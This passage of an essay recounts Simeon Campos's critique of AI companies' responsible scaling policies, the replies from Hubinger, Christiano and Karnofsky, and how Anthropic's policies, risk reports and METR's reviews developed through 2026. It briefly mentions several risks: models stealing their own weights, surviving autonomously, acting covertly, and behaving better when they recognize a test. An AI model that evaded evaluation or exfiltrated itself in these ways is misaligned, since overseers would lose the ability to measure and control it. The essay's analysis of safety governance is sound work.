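The most upvoted objection to the essay came from a commenter, alexrjl, who thought nobody should plan around a single date. Even people known for short timelines spread their probabilities widely. Kokotajlo's forecast, which Ord reproduces, is for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance that such AI arrives by then. His median is 2030, with a 10% chance that it takes until after 2050. Someone who shared this forecast and prepared only for the years before 2030 would be ignoring about half of the probability.

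Campos said that the best strategies in short timelines "have more variance", meaning that they can go very well or very badly. This claim worried alexrjl most. A risky strategy that looks good if AGI is certain to come soon can look foolish if AGI is probably further away, because the damage lasts into the years when a more patient approach would have worked better. When many people each decide alone whether to take such a risk, the most overconfident person is the most likely to go ahead.

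Campos accepted part of this. He wanted large funders to hedge, for instance by paying for AI safety work in China, but he thought that one person or a small organization can't prepare for every date and should aim to have solved their part of the problem by a particular year. His example of boldness was a badly needed organization whose founders are good but not ideal. A funder should wait for better founders if AGI is twenty years away, but should probably fund the organization now if it is seven years away. He thought funders' habits of caution came from fields where waiting does little harm. The example is sensible but mild, since a mediocre organization wastes some money and time, while a reckless campaign could turn a government against the whole field.

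By 2026 the debate had shifted to where effort does the most good. People often assume that short timelines offer more leverage because fewer people are working on them and the danger is greater. Forethought tested this by comparing worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is good, so the two authors each estimated how good that future would be by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of judgment or bargaining.

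One author estimated 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other estimated 0.044 and 0.068. Their estimates of how good the future will be differ by a factor of four or five, but both rate the 2035 world higher, by 29% and 54% respectively. On the second author's numbers, if the two dates are equally likely, someone who could cut the risk of takeover in the 2035 world by one percentage point should concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.5 points. Both authors rate 2045 below 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian countries, especially China, to have more influence by then. They admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

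They conclude that experienced people who can start immediately probably do the most good by preparing for short timelines, and that funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, since large sums take time to spend well. They think outreach to students is much less valuable if the deadline is 2027. Ord, however, thinks people working on AI risk may already be betting too heavily on an early date, and he lists training students among the slow projects worth starting now. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, which leaves a four-in-five chance that today's first-year students will graduate in time to help.

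## How did he think AI companies should manage risk?

The interview has a short chapter on auditing. An auditor needs requirements to check against, and in 2022 there were hardly any for a model like GPT-3. Campos worked on this problem for the next year. He soon joined standards committees, where, according to the Foresight Institute, he focused on risk management for large language models. Some other members managed the risks of cars and medical devices. He also spent several months studying safety rules in dangerous industries, especially nuclear power.

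On October 25, 2023, posting as simeon_c (2023), he argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that AI companies were inventing a weaker version of the risk management other industries already do. He was criticizing responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which a company states which protections it must have before it builds or releases models with given dangerous abilities. Anthropic had published the first RSP five weeks earlier.

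### How other industries do it

For example, the owners of a factory that stores chlorine near a town first set a risk tolerance, say a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a neighbor. They list the ways chlorine could escape, such as a leaking valve, a truck crash or sabotage, and estimate how likely each one is and how many people it could kill. If the total risk exceeds the tolerance, they store less chlorine or add safety valves, and recalculate. Once the factory is running, they watch for leaks and for hazards they missed, and they tell the neighbors how much risk the factory poses to them.

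The owners should set their risk tolerance first, because if they left it until last, they could set it at whatever risk their factory poses. They also carry the burden of proof. simeon_c counted "we don't know" as a failure, so the less a company understands its product, the harder it should be for the company to call it safe. He thought small failures mattered for the same reason. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened users even after months of testing, which did little harm but showed that its makers could not predict its behavior.

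He didn't think existing standards were good enough for AI. Experts from the medical device industry considered the international risk management standard, ISO 31000, and its AI version, ISO/IEC 23894, extremely weak. He still wanted companies to start from these standards because they contain the basic steps.

### How an RSP differs

Under a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company names the model abilities that would make its current protections inadequate, tests its models for them, and promises to improve the protections before going further. If it can't improve them in time, it stops. ARC Evals, the research group now called METR, developed and promoted the idea in 2023.

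Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version of May 2025, is a typical example. Anthropic could release a model if the model's abilities were well short of the thresholds. It could also release a model that had passed a threshold if it had put in place stricter protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which include filters against dangerous requests and better security against theft. If a model needed these protections before they were ready, Anthropic promised to reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels", but Campos would have wanted a number for the acceptable level.

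Some invented figures show why. Suppose that 50 people a year seriously try to use a model to build a weapon that could kill a million people, and that none of them could succeed without it. The agreed safeguards stop 90% of them, and the model enables one in 1,000 of the rest to succeed. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then 50 × 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 200. The company could release the model under a rule such as "stop if the model can do this, unless you have the agreed safeguards", but not under one such as "stop if the yearly chance of a million deaths exceeds one in 10,000", because the risk is fifty times too high. To meet the second rule, the safeguards would have to stop 99.8% of attempts.

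An ability threshold can also miss a weaker model. If a model would enable only one in 5,000 attackers to succeed, it might fall just short of the threshold, and the company would add no safeguards. The yearly chance of a successful attack would be 50 × 0.0002, or one in 100, twice as high as for the stronger model. A careful company would choose its thresholds and safeguards to avoid such results, but it would need an estimate like this one to do so.

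Campos compared the two approaches in detail:

| Step in ordinary risk management | Closest part of an RSP | What he thought was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Set a tolerance | Abilities that would make further scaling unsafe | A likelihood and severity of harm |
| Identify hazards | A few named dangers, such as help with bioweapons | A systematic search, including for abilities that are dangerous in combination |
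| Estimate the risk | Tests of what models can do | Any estimate of the risk itself |
| Reduce the risk | Required protections, or a pause | A way to tell when protections are sufficient |
| Monitor | Repeated tests | Little; he thought tests belonged here |
| Report | Publication and outside criticism | Telling the people exposed before they bear the risk |

### His charges and his remedies

Much of his criticism was about the word "unlikely". Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was unlikely to be able to survive on its own in the real world, and unlikely to get past even simple security and steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Campos replied that it matters enormously whether "unlikely" means one in ten or one in 1,000. Without a number, he argued, nobody can tell after such an event whether the company managed the risk badly or was just unlucky. He thought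 ARC Evals' example of a bioweapons threshold was equally arbitrary. The threshold was a model that could make most people with a life sciences degree about as good at developing such weapons as specialists with PhDs. He asked whether it would be fine if the model did this for only 10% of them.

He also objected to what he called the white knight clause, which lets a company that considers itself responsible go ahead with a dangerous model if it fears that less careful rivals will do so first. The company has to justify the decision to its board, its employees and the state. But every AI company thinks it has a good reason to be at the frontier, so any of them could use the clause. Campos acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version.

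He thought even the name "responsible scaling" painted a rosy picture, since it assumes that scaling will continue. He suggested calling it "catastrophic scaling" when a company couldn't rule out a 1% risk of extinction. He also objected that Anthropic had called the risk of misaligned AI "speculative" with very little argument, and had decided which protections would be sufficient for ASL-3 models while still working out how to measure their biological risks. He thought that when critics complained about the weaker policies companies actually wrote, defenders could praise the ambitious one that ARC Evals described.

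His remedies were modest for such a harsh essay. He wanted companies to rename RSPs "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state at the top that they could not show the commitments were sufficient and did not recommend them as public policy. Each company would point to a separate document describing what would be sufficient, and might promise to follow it if all its large competitors did too. An independent body would choose forecasters and risk experts to estimate, for instance, the yearly chance that China or Russia steals an ASL-3 model, and the consequences if one did. They would publish their methods but could keep some of their estimates private.

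### The defenders

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft its RSP, replied that he found the essay "very frustrating". He agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient, but he thought the disagreement was about whether passing them into law would make it easier or harder to pass better laws later. He expected repeated opportunities for new rules as AI became more economically important, and he thought Campos disagreed only because Campos expected AGI to arrive before anyone got a second chance.

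Hubinger also saw RSPs as a better kind of pause. Anyone who asks for a pause presumably has some idea of when it should end, and an RSP puts that condition in writing. He hoped that companies would commit to stopping when their models reached certain abilities, and that governments would then make those commitments compulsory. Before training a model that might be able to take over, a company would have to understand the model's inner workings well enough to show that it wasn't deceiving anyone. A company that couldn't show this would remain paused.

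Paul Christiano, who founded ARC Evals' parent organization, conceded more. He thought a very good RSP might cut the risk tenfold, and that Anthropic's first thresholds would very probably trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. But he thought it was reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction isn't "responsible", and that the name might be wrong. He considered regulation necessary and said he would have serious reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder.

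Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and married to Anthropic's president, wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him. But he called RSPs a "robustly good compromise" with people who held other views, because someone who thinks the danger is remote can still agree that certain warning signs would justify stopping. Campos asked him to put his support for a pause at the top of ARC Evals' proposal, so that nobody would think an RSP was enough. He also pointed out that the compromise left out everyone more worried than Karnofsky, many of whom had just objected to it. Karnofsky answered that he had meant a compromise with people who wanted less caution, since that was more likely to get results.

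Campos and Karnofsky also disagreed about whether first drafts of risk policies improve. Campos wanted an example of an industry that had greatly strengthened its rules within five years without waiting for large accidents. Karnofsky thought individual companies could revise their policies faster than whole industries revise their standards. Karnofsky was right about the speed, since Anthropic revised its policy eight times in under three years.

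It is less clear whether Anthropic's rules have become stricter. In October 2024, it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but it also doubled the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In May 2025, about a week before it first activated ASL-3 protections, it dropped the requirement that those protections stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that misusers were more likely to get around a model's filters than to steal the model. Still, the timing invites the suspicion that Anthropic could not have met the requirement.

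In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A voluntary practice therefore became law within about two years, as Hubinger had hoped. But developers still choose their own thresholds, which is roughly what Campos feared.

### Can anyone estimate a risk that has never happened?

Campos thought AI companies should manage risk the way the nuclear industry does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to have a calculated risk of core damage of no more than one in 10,000 per year, and operators of the best plants claim about one in a million. These risks are too small to measure by running a reactor, so engineers work out which combinations of failed pumps, valves and power supplies would melt the core, measure how often each part fails, and combine the results. Where they lack data, they ask experts to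 estimate independently, compare their reasoning and estimate again. In the 1970s nuclear engineers also knew too little to agree on the risk, but they got better at estimating it through practice.

The method can badly underestimate risk when failures share a cause. Two backup pumps that each fail one time in 1,000 should both fail one time in a million. But if there is also a one-in-10,000 chance of a flood that disables both, the real risk is about a hundred times higher. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. AI safeguards have a similar weakness because someone who finds a way around them can post it online for every attacker to use the same day.

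Nuclear engineers can at least compare their estimates with experience. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores. That is one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the American requirement allows, although many of these reactors were old designs.

Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked in the same way. Campos had asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Several answers were above 1%, and the highest was 5%. This was an informal poll of people likely to be worried. Anthropic has used ASL-3 protections since May 2025, but humanity's survival since then is only weak evidence against these estimates, because even a 5% yearly risk would leave about a 93% chance of surviving the first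 18 months.

Numbers are therefore more useful for some dangers than for others. Researchers assessing misuse can measure how often people get past a model's filters and how much the model helps a novice in a laboratory, though they still have to guess how many people want to commit mass murder. They have much less to measure when assessing misaligned AI, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. But Campos would have accepted a rough scale, with each step covering a factor of ten or more. Even that would show when two people who both say "unlikely" have in mind probabilities a hundredfold apart.

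SaferAI, the organization he founded, has since tried to put this into practice. In 2025 Campos and several coauthors published a framework that keeps ability thresholds but derives them from a risk tolerance. A company first decides how much harm it will accept, then works out which protections it needs at each level of ability to stay below that limit. SaferAI has also asked experts to estimate how much a model that can solve security puzzles of a given difficulty would raise a cyberattacker's chance of succeeding at one stage of an attack. These estimates are still opinions, but other experts can challenge them one step at a time.

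SaferAI also grades companies on how well they identify, analyze and reduce risks. In October 2024, Anthropic came first with 2.2 out of 5 and xAI last with 0. By July 2025 SaferAI had switched to percentages, and Anthropic led with 35%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. These grades measure how closely a company follows the procedures SaferAI recommends, so a company's grade might not reflect how safe its models are.

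### What companies do now

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy in a way that resembles both what Campos asked for and what he warned against. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says the industry-wide measures would probably work best if outside bodies judged whether each developer's safety arguments were adequate. It also promises to meet a higher standard if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors can show strong protections. These terms are close to the remedies Campos proposed in 2023.

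But Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This white knight argument now shapes the whole policy. If Anthropic relies heavily on comparing itself with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve. Campos had thought that answering to the board would do little to restrain a company in this position.

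Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. It said these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models" (Anthropic, 2026). Yet in August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still stated its main claims about misalignment in words, such as "low", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". Campos's 2023 objection applies to these claims too, unless each phrase stands for a range of probabilities and Anthropic says in advance which range is too high.

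Ability thresholds have also proved hard to measure. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". It now counts the threshold as crossed if models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement weakens the argument that thresholds are more practical than probabilities.

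METR had published a separate review on October 20, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR also thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. Anthropic's own argument likewise starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, and it lists as a limitation that they may be more capable of this than it believes. This argument weakens as models become more capable, so Anthropic will eventually need another one.

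Reviewers can reach such judgments because companies have begun to give them access. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in the company they examine and who understand how tests of AI can mislead. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. In November, OpenAI made similar agreements with METR and three other groups, under which OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

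This is far more auditing than anyone outside the companies could do in 2022, but readers still have to take much of it on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable worry, and Campos had also been willing to keep some answers private. But he wanted an independent body to choose the experts, and each company still chooses its own.

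At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed making some of this compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei still considers a pause in development neither feasible nor desirable. A pause in releases protects the public from misuse of the new models but does much less about the risks of automated AI research, which come mainly from models a company uses internally.
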